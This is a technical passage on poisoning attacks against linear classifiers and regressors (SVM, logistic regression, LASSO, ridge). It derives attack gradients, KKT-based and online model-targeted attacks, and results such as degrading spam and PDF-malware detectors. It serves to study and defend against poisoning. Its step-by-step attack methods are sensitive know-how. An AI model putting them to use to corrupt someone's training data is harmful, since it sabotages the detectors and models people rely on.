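Bilevel problems are hard even when everything in them is linear. Buchheim (2023) sketches the reason in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*. Suppose the outer player chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and the inner player chooses the largest $y$ with $y\le x$ and $y\le1-x$. The inner player's answer is the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$. If the outer player has to make $y$ zero, $x$ must be 0 or 1. A linear inner problem can thus force yes-or-no choices, and problems made of many such choices are NP-hard in general.

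A penalty on $y$ has the same effect, and *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* uses one to encode the knapsack problem. Suppose the items have sizes 3 and 5 and the limit is 6. Without the penalty, the outer player would take the whole item of size 5 and a third of the item of size 3, for a total of 6. With a penalty of 26 per unit of $y$, taking that third adds a penalty of $26/3$, so the player takes only the item of size 5. Buchheim also cites a proof that even checking whether a given solution is locally optimal is NP-hard.

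If the objectives can be polynomials, the problem is harder still. Bolte and colleagues place it one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. They also show that the outer player's objective can jump even when both levels are smooth, and that requiring the inner problem to be convex doesn't help much. Requiring strong convexity helps more, because if the inner problem is also smooth and unconstrained, its solution varies smoothly.

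These theorems cover whole classes of problems, and poisoning a regularized classifier is a special case. Papers on poisoning often cite them to justify settling for local optima. That is reasonable as motivation, but it doesn't prove that attacking penalized logistic regression, for example, is NP-hard. The inner problem in Buchheim's construction has a kink at $x=\frac12$, which a smooth and strongly convex learner cannot reproduce. The favorable results don't carry over either. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (2026), linear bilevel problems become tractable when the number of inner variables or inner constraints is fixed, but poisoning isn't linear because the poison point's features multiply the model's parameters.

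Finding the best attack can be hard even when the learner is strongly convex. The outer problem still requires maximizing a non-concave function over a box, which is NP-hard in general even without an inner problem. This gives a defender little protection, because the hardness applies to finding the best attack in the worst case, and the 2012 attack did damage using local maxima.

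## Logistic regression, ridge regression and the LASSO

Most of the difficulties with the SVM come from the kink in the hinge loss, which makes the gradient jump whenever a training point moves onto or off the margin. Logistic regression and ridge regression have no kinks, so the implicit gradient for smooth learners applies to them unchanged. The LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, has a smooth loss but a kink in its penalty. The published attack on it uses a formula that differs from the true derivative.

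### Logistic regression

For training example $i$, let $\sigma_i=1/(1+e^{-y_if(x_i)})$ be the probability that the model assigns to the example's own label. With the penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ on the weights and none on the bias, the stationarity conditions are

$$-\sum_i(1-\sigma_i)\,y_ix_i+\lambda w=0,\qquad-\sum_i(1-\sigma_i)\,y_i=0,$$

where the sums include the poison point. Solving the first condition for the $w$ outside the sum gives $w=\frac1\lambda\sum_i(1-\sigma_i)y_ix_i$. This is the SVM's weighted sum of training examples, with $C(1-\sigma_i)$ in place of the dual weight $\alpha_i$ and $C=1/\lambda$. Here the weight always lies strictly between $0$ and $C$, so no example can turn into a reserve or error point.

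The Hessian with respect to $w$ and the mixed derivative are

$$H=\sum_i\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)\,x_ix_i^\top+\lambda I,\qquad\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_c}=-(1-\sigma_c)\,y_cI+\sigma_c(1-\sigma_c)\,x_cw^\top .$$

As before, the first term of the mixed derivative comes from the direction of the poison point's pull and the second from its strength. The first is large when the model gives the poison point's label a low probability. The second has a factor $\sigma_c(1-\sigma_c)$, which peaks at $\frac14$ when the model gives both labels equal probability. If the model classifies the point correctly with high confidence, both terms are close to zero and the attack barely moves the point.

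Mei and Zhu derived these expressions in 2015, with two slips that matter to anyone who implements them. First, their Hessian uses the symbol for the weight on the attacker's effort instead of the symbol for the learner's penalty weight. In their experiment, the attacker's weight is 0.01 and the learner's is 100, if we convert it from the solver's setting $C=0.01$. Second, they leave out the stationarity condition for the bias.

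Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, include the bias and make the attacker's objective the logistic loss on clean validation data. In the notation used here, their linear system is

$$\begin{pmatrix}H&h\\h^\top&h_0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\partial w/\partial x_c\\\partial b/\partial x_c\end{pmatrix}=-\begin{pmatrix}\partial G/\partial x_c\\\sigma_c(1-\sigma_c)\,w^\top\end{pmatrix},$$

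with $h=\sum_i\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)x_i$ and $h_0=\sum_i\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)$. If $h$ happens to be zero, the system splits in two and the weights respond just as they would with a fixed bias. Otherwise the bias feeds back on the weights, and leaving it out gives the wrong gradient.

Because the objective is smooth, the attacker can take long steps. Demontis and colleagues choose each step length by a line search with at most 20 trials, and their attacks typically converge after about a hundred iterations. They also reprint the SVM gradient in compact form. The formula includes the minus sign missing from the 2012 paper if the dual weights carry the labels' signs, as they do in SecML.

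The earlier one-parameter example shows how the choice of loss changes the attack. The clean points are again $x=1$ with label $+1$ and $x=-1$ with label $-1$, the poison point has label $-1$, and $\lambda=1$. The learner now minimizes the logistic loss, and the attacker maximizes that loss on a validation point at $x=1$ with label $+1$. On clean data, the learner returns $\hat w=0.675$, and the validation loss is 0.412.

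| $x_c$ | $\hat w$ | First term | Second term | $d\hat w/dx_c$ | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-10$ | $0.682$ | $0.001$ | $-0.007$ | $0.004$ | $0.409$ |
| $-1$ | $0.880$ | $0.293$ | $-0.182$ | $-0.068$ | $0.347$ |
| $1$ | $0.287$ | $0.571$ | $0.070$ | $-0.370$ | $0.560$ |
| $2$ | $0$ | $0.500$ | $0$ | $-0.200$ | $0.693$ |
| $6.05$ | $-0.211$ | $0.218$ | $-0.218$ | $0$ | $0.804$ |
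| $10$ | $-0.191$ | $0.129$ | $-0.214$ | $0.007$ | $0.793$ |

On the right, the results resemble those for least squares. The classifier reverses once $x_c$ passes 2, and the damage peaks where the two terms cancel, at 6.05 instead of 4.65. On the left, a correctly labelled point far out still shrank the parameter toward zero under the squared loss, because its score overshot its label. The logistic loss hardly penalizes such a point, so an attacker who starts to the left of about $-1.43$ moves further left and ends with the same loss as an unpoisoned model. An attacker who starts at $-1$ moves right and reaches the better maximum, whereas with the squared loss the same start led left.

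### Steering the learner toward a target model

Mei and Zhu did not try to raise the error rate. In their classification experiments, the attacker edits the features of the existing training examples, all of them if necessary, to minimize the sum of risk and effort,

$$\tfrac12\|\hat w(X)-w^*\|^2+\tfrac\kappa2\|X-X_0\|^2 .$$

Here $w^*$ is the target model, $X_0$ contains the original features, $X$ the altered ones, and $\kappa$ sets the price of changing the data. (They write $\lambda$ for $\kappa$.) For logistic regression, the adjoint method needs one vector $v$, the solution of $Hv=\hat w-w^*$, if we again leave the bias aside. The gradient with respect to example $i$ is then

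$$(1-\sigma_i)\,y_iv-\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)\,(x_i^\top v)\,w+\kappa\,(x_i-x_{0,i}).$$

The attacker is minimizing, so each step goes against this gradient. The first term therefore moves positive examples along $-v$ and negative examples along $+v$, and it moves poorly fitted examples the most.

That pattern appears in their experiment on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails described by 57 numerical features, most of which are percentages of particular words or characters. The attacker wants a logistic regression filter to ignore the word "credit", which helps to identify spam. Mei and Zhu created the target model by setting the "credit" feature to zero in every email and training on the edited data. They also used this data set as their baseline attack, since it produces the target model by construction. The gradient attack reduced the risk to zero with an effort of 232, against 390 for the baseline.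 It lowered the "credit" value in spam and raised it in legitimate mail. A reversed correlation in some emails can cancel the correct one in others, so the attacker doesn't have to erase the word everywhere.

The reported zero must be zero only to the precision of the plot. If the trained model matched the target exactly, the gradient of the risk would vanish but the effort term would still pull the data back toward the original, so an exact match can't be the minimum. The formulation also doesn't keep the features realistic, because the attacker may choose any real numbers, including negative word percentages.

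The SVM experiment used 1,600 wines with 11 measured properties, each standardized to mean zero and standard deviation one, and a binary label for quality. The attacker wanted to make it look as if only alcohol mattered. Mei and Zhu built the target model by relabelling the wines according to whether their alcohol content was above average and training an SVM on those labels. The naive attack here moved each wine to the nearest position where it had no hinge loss under the target model, which took an effort of 515. The gradient attack took 370 and mostly changed the alcohol values.

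So using the gradient reduced the effort by 28% on the wines and 41% on the emails, but the baselines were rather crude and the edits were still large. With $\kappa=0.1$, an effort of 370 corresponds to a root-mean-square move of about 2.2 standard deviations per wine, if the reported figure follows the definition of effort. An attacker who can edit a whole training set this much has much more access than one who adds a few points to it.

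In the third experiment the attacker changes the responses of an ordinary least-squares regression, and no gradient method is necessary. The data are the number of days for which Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. The fitted slope is about $-0.1$ days per year, a warming trend, and the attacker wants to flatten it. The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the responses,

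$$\hat\beta=\sum_ia_iy_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{t_i-1950}{85{,}850},$$

where $t_i$ is the year and 85,850 is the sum of the squared distances from 1950. The attacker adds $\delta_i$ to each response so that $\sum_ia_i\delta_i=0.1$.

If the effort is the sum of squared changes (the $\ell_2$ version), the solution with the least effort is proportional to $a_i$, which gives $\delta_i=0.1\,(t_i-1950)$. The changes are spread across the record, from five days fewer in 1900 to five days more in 2000. If the effort is the sum of absolute changes ($\ell_1$), the attacker should change only the year where a day has the most influence, at the end of the record. Adding about 172 days to the value for 2000 alone flattens the line.

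| Attack | Largest change | Sum of absolute changes | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ effort | 5 days | 255 | 859 |
| $\ell_1$ effort | 172 days | 172 | 29,480 |

Mei and Zhu plot both solutions. In the $\ell_1$ solution only the rightmost point moves, and its nearly half a year of extra ice is easy to spot. They suggest that analysts check extreme points first, but this only works against an attacker who minimizes the $\ell_1$ effort, since one who minimizes the $\ell_2$ effort reaches the same slope without changing any year by more than five days.

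### An SVM gradient with fixed dual weights

To attack the SVM, Mei and Zhu differentiate the condition $w=\sum_j\alpha_jy_jx_j$ and obtain

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_i}=\alpha_iy_iI$$

for every support vector. This is the direct effect only. They note that the data determine the dual weights, but their derivative treats the weights as constants and so omits $\sum_jy_jx_j\,(\partial\alpha_j/\partial x_i)^\top$, the response that Biggio and colleagues had calculated with the bordered system. For the derivation of the SVM condition itself, Mei and Zhu refer to a longer technical report from November 2014, which the paper cites as TR1813 and the university's archive lists as TR1819.

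How much does the omission matter? Suppose the attacker moves an error point $x_i$ by a small amount $dx_i$. Its own weight stays at $C$, so the direct effect on $w$ is $Cy_i\,dx_i$. The weights of the margin points adjust, and since their adjustments must balance between the classes, they can only add a combination of differences $x_j-x_k$ between margin points. All the margin points also have to stay on the margin, so the total change in $w$ must be perpendicular to every such difference. The exact derivative is therefore

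$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_i}=Cy_iP,$$

where $P$ is the projection that removes all directions spanned by differences between margin points. Fixing the dual weights amounts to replacing $P$ with the identity matrix.

A first-order argument explains why the attack could still work with the approximate gradient. Let $r=\hat w-w^*$. For an error point, the exact gradient of the risk is $Cy_iPr$ and the approximate one is $Cy_ir$. Their inner product is $C^2\|Pr\|^2\ge 0$, so a small step against the approximate gradient doesn't raise the risk to first order. The argument doesn't cover margin points, whose own conditions contain $x_i$ directly, or the combined objective with the effort term.

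In low dimensions the approximation may even help the attacker. With 11 features, 12 margin points in general position span every direction, so $P$ is zero and the exact gradient is zero for every error point. Such a solution is plausible with 1,600 wines and $C=1$, because the hinge losses far outweigh the penalty. An attacker using the exact derivative could then change the model only through the few margin points, while one using the approximate formula would keep moving the error points until some of them stopped being error points.

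### Ridge regression, the LASSO and the elastic net

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked three linear learners that share the squared loss and differ only in the penalty. The learner minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tfrac12\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

Ridge regression uses the penalty $\Omega=\frac12\|w\|^2$, and the LASSO uses the sum of absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$. The elastic net adds the two, multiplying the LASSO penalty by $\rho$ and the ridge penalty by $1-\rho$. The LASSO penalty pushes each weight toward zero with the same force however small the weight is, so features that contribute little get a weight of exactly zero. The LASSO therefore also selects features.

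Differentiating the stationarity conditions for $w$ and $b$ gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma+\lambda V&\mu\\\mu^\top&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\partial w/\partial x_c\\\partial b/\partial x_c\end{pmatrix}=-\frac1n\begin{pmatrix}x_cw^\top+(f(x_c)-y_c)I\\w^\top\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_ix_ix_i^\top$ and $\mu$ is the mean of the features. The matrix $V$ is the second derivative of the penalty, which is $I$ for ridge, $(1-\rho)I$ for the elastic net and $0$ for the LASSO. The right-hand side has the same two terms as for logistic regression, but the squared loss has constant curvature, so $x_cw^\top$ appears without a factor that fades for confident predictions.

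The attacker in Xiao and colleagues' work maximizes the learner's objective, including the penalty, on the available clean data. The gradient of this objective contains $\lambda r^\top\,\partial w/\partial x_c$, where $r$ is the slope of the penalty. For the LASSO, $r_k$ is $+1$ if the weight $w_k$ is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. At zero the absolute value has a kink, so any number from $-1$ to $1$ is a valid slope, called a subgradient. With 80 zero weights, the attacker therefore seems to have an 80-dimensional range of possible directions.

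Stationarity removes the ambiguity. At the optimum the slope of the loss and the slope of the penalty must cancel, so

$$r=-\frac1{\lambda n}\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i,$$

and everything on the right is known once the learner is trained. Xiao and colleagues use this value and follow a single gradient. (In their algorithm as printed, the line search accepts a step when the attacker's objective falls. Since the attacker maximizes, the inequality should point the other way.)

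### Which LASSO weights can move

The linear system is exact for ridge regression. For the LASSO, it treats every $r_k$ as constant, which is correct only for non-zero weights. If a weight is zero and its $r_k$ lies strictly between $-1$ and $1$, a small move of the poison point changes $r_k$ but leaves the weight at zero.

In an example with two features and no bias, the learner minimizes half the summed squared errors plus $\frac12(|w_1|+|w_2|)$. The clean examples are $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with label $+1$, and the poison point $(p,q)$ starts as a copy of the second with its label flipped. At $(0,1)$ the learner returns $w=(0.375,\,0)$. The two examples at $(0,1)$ have opposite labels, so the second feature is useless and $r_2=0$. The two ways of calculating the derivatives disagree on the second weight:

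| | System as printed | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| $\partial w_1/\partial p$ | $-0.25$ | $-0.25$ |
| $\partial w_1/\partial q$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $\partial w_2/\partial p$ | $-0.1875$ | $0$ |
| $\partial w_2/\partial q$ | $-0.5$ | $0$ |

If $q$ rises from 1 to 1.5, $r_2$ falls from 0 to $-1$ while $w_2$ stays at zero. The weight becomes negative only when $q$ exceeds 1.5.

Suppose the attacker maximizes half the squared error on a validation point $(1,1)$ with label $+1$, where the loss is initially 0.195. The exact gradient points directly right, and a step of length 0.4 in that direction raises the loss to 0.271. The printed system gives a diagonal direction, and a step of the same length raises the loss to only 0.242, because most of the step is aimed at changing a weight that doesn't respond to it.

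The exact derivative comes from research on tuning the LASSO. Bertrand, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit differentiation of Lasso-type models for hyperparameter optimization*, differentiate the trained weights with respect to the penalty. The derivative is zero for every zero weight, and the rest follows from a linear system that contains only the features with non-zero weights. The same restriction applies to a poison point. Let $A$ be the set of these active features. Without a bias,

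$$\frac{\partial w_A}{\partial x_c}=-\frac1n\,\Sigma_{AA}^{-1}\big[x_cw^\top+(f(x_c)-y_c)I\big]_A,\qquad\frac{\partial w_k}{\partial x_c}=0\ \text{ for }k\notin A,$$

where the subscript on the bracket selects the rows in $A$. Besides being exact, this system is smaller. It also makes the choice of subgradient irrelevant to the attack, because each uncertain $r_k$ multiplies a derivative that is zero. The elastic net needs the same correction, with $(1-\rho)\lambda$ added to the diagonal of $\Sigma_{AA}$.

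The exact gradient has a serious drawback for an attacker who wants to disrupt feature selection. A feature with zero weight doesn't affect the poison point's score, so its column in the bracket is zero on all the active rows. The gradient for that feature is then also zero, and the attacker never changes a feature that the learner currently ignores. An attack that follows the exact gradient can push features out of the model, but the gradient gives no direction for bringing a particular new one in. The printed system does give a direction for the ignored features, as it did for $q$ in the example, which may be part of why it worked in practice.

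*On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) avoids the kink by smoothing the learner. It gives each weight $w_k$ a bound $u_k$, penalizes the bounds instead of the absolute weights, and replaces the constraints $-u_k\le w_k\le u_k$ with a logarithmic barrier that grows without limit as a weight approaches its bound. The smoothed solution approaches the LASSO's as the barrier parameter $t$ grows. The barrier makes the KKT conditions differentiable and changes the linear system only by adding a positive number to each diagonal entry. As $t$ grows, this number shrinks toward zero for active weights and grows without limit for zero weights, which keeps the zero weights fixed.

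In the example above, the smoothed derivative of $w_2$ with respect to $q$ is $-1/(2+t/4)$, which is $-0.25$ at $t=8$ and $-0.005$ at $t=800$. It approaches $-0.5$, the value from the printed system, as $t$ shrinks to zero, and the exact value of zero as $t$ grows. A moderate $t$ thus keeps some information about the ignored features but makes the derivative less accurate for the real learner.

The attacker in Li and colleagues' work can use that information because the objective specifies whether to suppress each feature's weight, enlarge it, or leave it unchanged to make the attack less conspicuous. The attacker may change the responses or the features of the whole data set within a fixed budget. Li and colleagues also extend the method to the group LASSO, which selects or drops features in predefined groups.

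The LASSO solution has no single derivative at a point where a weight is about to become non-zero. At $q=1.5$ in the example, the slope of $w_2$ is 0 on the left and $-0.31$ on the right. *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation for Machine Learning and Optimization* (2021) extends the implicit function theorem to such points by using a set of possible derivatives. For the LASSO, each feature whose weight is about to become non-zero contributes a factor that can take any value from 0 to 1. In the example, the resulting set includes every slope between $-0.31$ and 0.

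### Poisoning a detector of malicious PDF files

Xiao and colleagues tested their attack on malware detection in PDF files. These files can carry scripts and executable code, which a detector can look for by counting a file's structural keywords. From a set of 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless files, they took the first 1,000 in chronological order and extracted 114 keywords. They capped each count at 20 and divided it by 20, so that every feature lay between 0 and 1. The cap also limits the attacker, who could otherwise gain unlimited influence over the training by adding keywords to a file. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000, and averaged the results over five random draws.

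Without poison, the LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net all made very few errors. When poison points made up 20% of the combined training set (75 added to the 300 clean files), the LASSO's error rose from about 2% to 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Adding copies of random training files with flipped labels did much less harm. This comparison is important because 75 wrong labels among 375 would hurt most learners even without optimization. The results were about the same when the attacker had only a surrogate training set.

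The 2012 attack on digits reached a similar error with a much smaller share of poison, but it

used a different learner and different data. A digit image can have a Euclidean norm of up to 28, while a file with 114 features between 0 and 1 can only reach 10.7, so a single poison point can do less damage here. The clean training set here was also three times as large.

Feature selection broke down much earlier than classification. To measure this, Xiao and colleagues ranked the keywords by absolute weight, took the top $k$ with and without poison, and calculated a stability index due to Kuncheva. If the two lists have $m$ of their $k$ features in common, out of $d$ in total, the index is

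$$I=\frac{md-k^2}{k(d-k)} .$$

The index equals 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. With 114 keywords and $k=30$, two random lists share about 8 keywords on average. For the LASSO, the index fell almost to zero after at most 15 poison files were added, which made up less than 5% of the combined training set.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the attacker can control feature selection almost arbitrarily. A narrower reading is that their attacker scrambled the selection, since control would mean causing a set of features the attacker chose to be selected. Li and colleagues aim for this kind of control, but their attacker can edit the whole data set.

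### Why ridge regression held up better

An example with two identical features shows how feature selection can break down while predictions barely change. The only clean example is $(1,1)$ with response 1, the model has no bias term, and the learner minimizes half the sum of squared errors plus either $\frac12\|w\|_1$ or $\frac14\|w\|^2$. The attacker adds the point $(0.1,\,0)$ with label $-1$ or $+1$.

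| Poison label | LASSO weights | Ridge weights |
|---|---|---|
| none | any non-negative pair that adds up to $0.5$ | $(0.40,\,0.40)$ |
| $-1$ | $(0,\,0.50)$ | $(0.28,\,0.48)$ |
| $+1$ | $(0.59,\,0)$ | $(0.51,\,0.32)$ |

The LASSO objective is the same whichever copy gets the weight, so a very weak poison point determines which copy is selected. The prediction for the clean example changes little, from 0.50 to at most 0.59. Ridge regression spreads the weight over both copies and still selects both when attacked, although ranking the features by weight size would give a different order. PDF keywords that tend to occur together could behave similarly, which would explain why the LASSO's list of keywords became nearly random long before its error reached 20%.

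Xiao and colleagues similarly attribute ridge regression's advantage to the fact that it selected more features and spread the weights more evenly, which reduces each training point's influence on the selection. The linear system is consistent with this explanation, since ridge, unlike the LASSO, adds $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry and so limits the response even when features are nearly redundant.

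They also explain why the LASSO is vulnerable to poisoning even though its penalty has a reputation for robustness, which concerns random noise. Selecting fewer features makes the model vary less from one sample to the next but increases its systematic error, or bias. Poison points all shift the model in a direction the attacker has chosen, so they add to the bias, which averaging doesn't remove.

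The advantage in classification error was small, however, and came from five draws of a single data set. Each learner also had its own tuned penalty weight, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength.

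## Using the optimality conditions as constraints

So far the attacker has retrained the learner after every step and differentiated the stationarity condition to find the next step. The attacker can also choose the parameters the learner should return, then solve the stationarity condition for the poison points, which are its only remaining unknowns.

### Cancelling the clean gradient

Let $w^*$ be the target model. A strongly convex learner returns $w^*$ exactly when the gradient of its training objective is zero there. With the poison points on the left and everything else on the right, the condition is

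$$\sum_c\nabla_w\ell(w^*;x_c,y_c)=-\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_w\ell(w^*;x_i,y_i)+\lambda w^*\Big).$$

The right-hand side is a constant vector that the attacker computes once. At the target parameters, the poison points' loss gradients must cancel the combined gradient of the clean-data loss and the penalty.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang call this the KKT attack in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They move the poison points to minimize the squared length of the difference between the two sides. The search needs no Hessian, and the attacker trains the model only at the end, to check the result. If a difference $r$ remains, the trained model lies within $\|r\|/\lambda$ of the target, by the same bound that applies to a solver that stops early. Mei and Zhu also fixed a target model, but they retrained at every step.

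For the one-parameter least-squares classifier with a poison point labelled $-1$, the equation is

$$x_c+w^*x_c^2=2-3w^* .$$

The target $w^*=0$ requires $x_c=2$, which agrees with the earlier table. The target $w^*=-0.2$ requires the left side to equal 2.6, but $x_c-0.2x_c^2$ never exceeds 1.25, its value at $x_c=2.5$, so one or two poison points can't produce this model. Three points can, for example if all lie at 1.116, where each contributes 0.867.

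For an SVM, the gradient of the hinge loss on an error point is $-y_cx_c$, which is linear in the features. In the earlier SVM example with two training points, the parameters were $(1,-2q)$ as long as the poison point $(p,q)$ was an error point. The target $w^*=(1,-1)$ therefore requires only $q=\frac12$, and $p$ can be anything between $-\frac12$ and $\frac12$. With many features, the attacker's problem is convex once the number of poison points in each class is fixed. For logistic regression the problem stays non-convex, because each point's gradient is scaled by a factor that depends on the point's position.

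The difficulty has moved to the choice of target. The original bilevel problem amounts to finding the most damaging model among all those that the attacker's budget can produce, and the gradient equation only tests one candidate at a time. Koh and colleagues choose candidates with a heuristic. They add label-flipped copies of some test examples to the clean data, train on the mixture, and use the result as the target. Since this model minimizes the loss on the mixture, its average loss on the clean data is at most

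$$L_{\text{clean}}(w_{\text{clean}})+\frac{n_{\text{flip}}}{n}\,L_{\text{flip}}(w_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $w_{\text{clean}}$ is the model trained on clean data alone. If there are few flipped copies and the clean model fits them tolerably, the target can't be much worse on the clean data than the best model, so a few poison points have a chance of tipping the balance. This argument is informal and doesn't guarantee that the target is reachable. In practice they generate many candidates and keep the one that does the most damage. On the Enron collection of emails, they had 48 candidates left after discarding the clearly inferior ones, and tried seven ways of dividing the poison between the classes for each.

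### Two locations are enough

Koh and colleagues prove that an attacker in binary classification needs only two distinct poison points, one per class, to reach a target model. The result holds when the learner is an SVM or a logistic regression and the positions open to the attacker form a fixed convex set for each class, such as a box. If some set of $q$ poison points produces a model, then copies of just two points produce the same model, with at most $q$ copies in total. The number of copies of each point may be fractional.

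The proof merges points of the same class. In logistic regression, the strength $p$ of a poison point's pull is the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. Two points $x_1$ and $x_2$ with strengths $p_1$ and $p_2$ have the same combined pull as

$$\frac{p_1+p_2}{\tilde p}\ \text{ copies of }\ \tilde x=\frac{p_1x_1+p_2x_2}{p_1+p_2},$$

where $\tilde p$ is the strength at $\tilde x$. The new point lies between the old ones, so it belongs to the same convex set. It remains to show that the number of copies is at most 2. The logarithm of the strength is a concave function of the score, so by Jensen's inequality $\tilde p$ is at least the average of $p_1$ and $p_2$. Repeating the merge leaves one location per class.

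For the target $w^*=1$, $b=0$, two poison points labelled $-1$ at $1.099$ and $-1.099$ have strengths 0.75 and 0.25. The merged point is their strength-weighted average, 0.549. Its strength is 0.634, so the attacker needs $1/0.634=1.58$ copies to match the pair's total strength of 1.

An attacker can't submit 1.58 training examples, and rounding up to two would change the model. Moving the two copies doesn't help if the learner has a bias term, because their strengths must also add up to the same total as before. So two identical copies would each need a strength of 0.5 at position 0.549, but the target model gives a strength of 0.634 there. Rounding hardly matters with hundreds of poison points, but it can with two or three.

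The theorem extends to any loss $c(-yf(x))$ where $c$ is convex, increasing and twice differentiable and the ratio $c''/c'$ never increases. This includes the exponential loss but not the squared loss, which isn't monotone. For an SVM with $k$ classes, $k(k-1)$ distinct points suffice, or 90 for the ten digits. The theorem is stated for a learner that minimizes the average loss plus a penalty, but the proof assumes that the penalty's weight relative to the summed loss doesn't depend on the number of training points. Otherwise, using fewer copies would itself change the model.

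This makes the attacker's search much smaller. With 784 pixels, the attacker chooses 1,568 numbers and a split between the classes, however large the budget. Concentrating the poison also helps it pass some data filters. However, the theorem doesn't reduce every poisoning problem to two locations. Costa and colleagues point out that it doesn't preserve whole numbers of points or a prescribed number in each class, so they don't use it for their exact formulation.

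### Adding one point at a time

The KKT attack needs to know its budget in advance, and it gives no assurance that the learner will end up near the target. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, build the poison set point by point instead. At each step, the attacker

1. trains the model $w_t$ on the clean data and the poison so far,
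2. finds the example $(x,y)$ for which $\ell(w_t;x,y)-\ell(w^*;x,y)$ is largest, and
3. adds that example to the training set.

The target fits the chosen example much better than the current model does, so adding it favours the target. The features need bounds, since otherwise the difference between the two models' losses generally has no maximum. That maximum also measures how far the current model is from the target. If it is at most $\epsilon$, the current model's loss exceeds the target's by at most $\epsilon$ on every possible input. For the hinge loss, the parameters are then close too.

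The convergence proof treats training as a game of online learning, in which a player repeatedly picks a model and then receives a loss function. Retraining on everything seen so far is a standard strategy called "follow the leader". Its regret $\alpha(T)$ is the extra loss after $T$ rounds compared with the best single model in hindsight. For a Lipschitz loss and a strongly convex penalty, the regret grows only like $\log T$. The target can't beat the best model in hindsight, so the loss differences over all the rounds can't add up to more than the regret plus the target's initial disadvantage on the clean data. The smallest of them is at most the average, and after $T$ poison points the attacker therefore has a model with

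$$\epsilon\le\frac{\alpha(T)+F_{\text{clean}}(w^*)-F_{\text{clean}}(w_{\text{clean}})}{\gamma T},$$

where $F_{\text{clean}}$ is the summed clean loss with its penalty. (The theorem as printed leaves out the difference in penalty, which appears in the proof. It is a constant, so the rate stays at $\log T/T$.)

The guarantee requires an attainable target, meaning a model that the learner would return for some training set. That training set need not contain the clean data. The constant $\gamma$ depends on the target and shrinks as the target approaches the edge of what is attainable. Suya and colleagues treat $\gamma$ as always positive, but at the edge it can be zero, which makes the bound vacuous.

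They also prove a lower bound on the number of poison points. Pick any rival model $w$. On the clean data the rival beats the target by some amount, and the poison has to make up the difference, so the number of poison points is at least

$$\frac{F_{\text{clean}}(w^*)-F_{\text{clean}}(w)}{\max_{x,y}\big[f(w;x,y)-f(w^*;x,y)\big]},$$

where $f$ is the loss on one example plus that example's share of the penalty. Every rival gives a valid bound, and the attacker keeps the highest. In the least-squares example with the target $-0.2$, where the penalty is fixed and belongs entirely to the clean part, the rival $w=0$ gives 0.92 and $w=-0.1$ gives 1.47. As the rival approaches the target the bound rises to 2.08, which is also $2.6/1.25$, the ratio from the gradient equation. The attacker needs three points, and three are enough.

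Suya and colleagues ran the online attack until it came close to the target, then gave the KKT attack the same number of points. Some tests used the Adult data, where the attacker wants a chosen group of low-income people classified as high-income. Others used the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, where the attacker wants a higher overall error. The table gives five of the cases.

| Learner and target | Poison points | Accuracy after KKT attack | After online attack |
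|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Adult, first group | 1,866 | 15.4% | 0.5% |
| Logistic, Adult, second group | 1,630 | 95.8% | 0.5% |
| SVM, digits, 10% error | 5,458 | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| SVM, digits, 15% error | 6,192 | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| Logistic, digits, 15% error | 3,907 | 97.1% | 87.1% |

For Adult, accuracy is measured on the chosen group. The two attacks do about equally well against SVMs trained on the digits, but the KKT attack mostly fails against logistic regression. Suya and colleagues attribute this failure to its non-convex search. The second step of the online attack is also a non-convex problem for logistic regression, but an easier one.

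For SVMs, the lower bound indicates how many of the online attack's points might be unnecessary. Suya and colleagues calculated the bound for the model the attack actually produced, because the attack only approximately reaches its target model. For the first Adult group, the bound was 1,667 points and the attack used 1,866, so a better attack could save at most 199 points. For the digits with a 5% error target, the bound was 874 and the attack used 1,737, so an attack with about half as many points may be possible.

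These budgets are large. The digit training set has 13,007 images, so the 5,458 points that brought the SVM's error to about 10% equal 42% of the clean set's size. Biggio and colleagues had done more damage in 2012 with a single point, though against only 100 clean images. The lower bound applies to one particular model, so it doesn't show that a 10% error always takes thousands of points. Many other models have the same error, and some may take fewer points to reach.

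### Which models a budget can reach

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, give a test for linear models that requires no search over rivals. Multiply both sides of the gradient equation by the target $w^*$, and leave the penalty aside. An example with margin $t=yf(x)$ then contributes $t\,\ell'(t)$, which for the logistic loss is

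$$\frac{-t}{1+e^t}\ \ge\ -0.278 .$$

The minimum is at $t=1.278$, and there is no upper limit. Let $A$ be the average contribution of the clean examples. If $A$ is positive, each poison point can offset at most 0.278 of it, so the number of poison points, as a share of the clean set, must be at least

$$\tau=\frac{A}{0.278}\approx3.6\,A .$$

For the hinge loss the limit is 1 instead of 0.278. If $A$ is negative, any budget will do.

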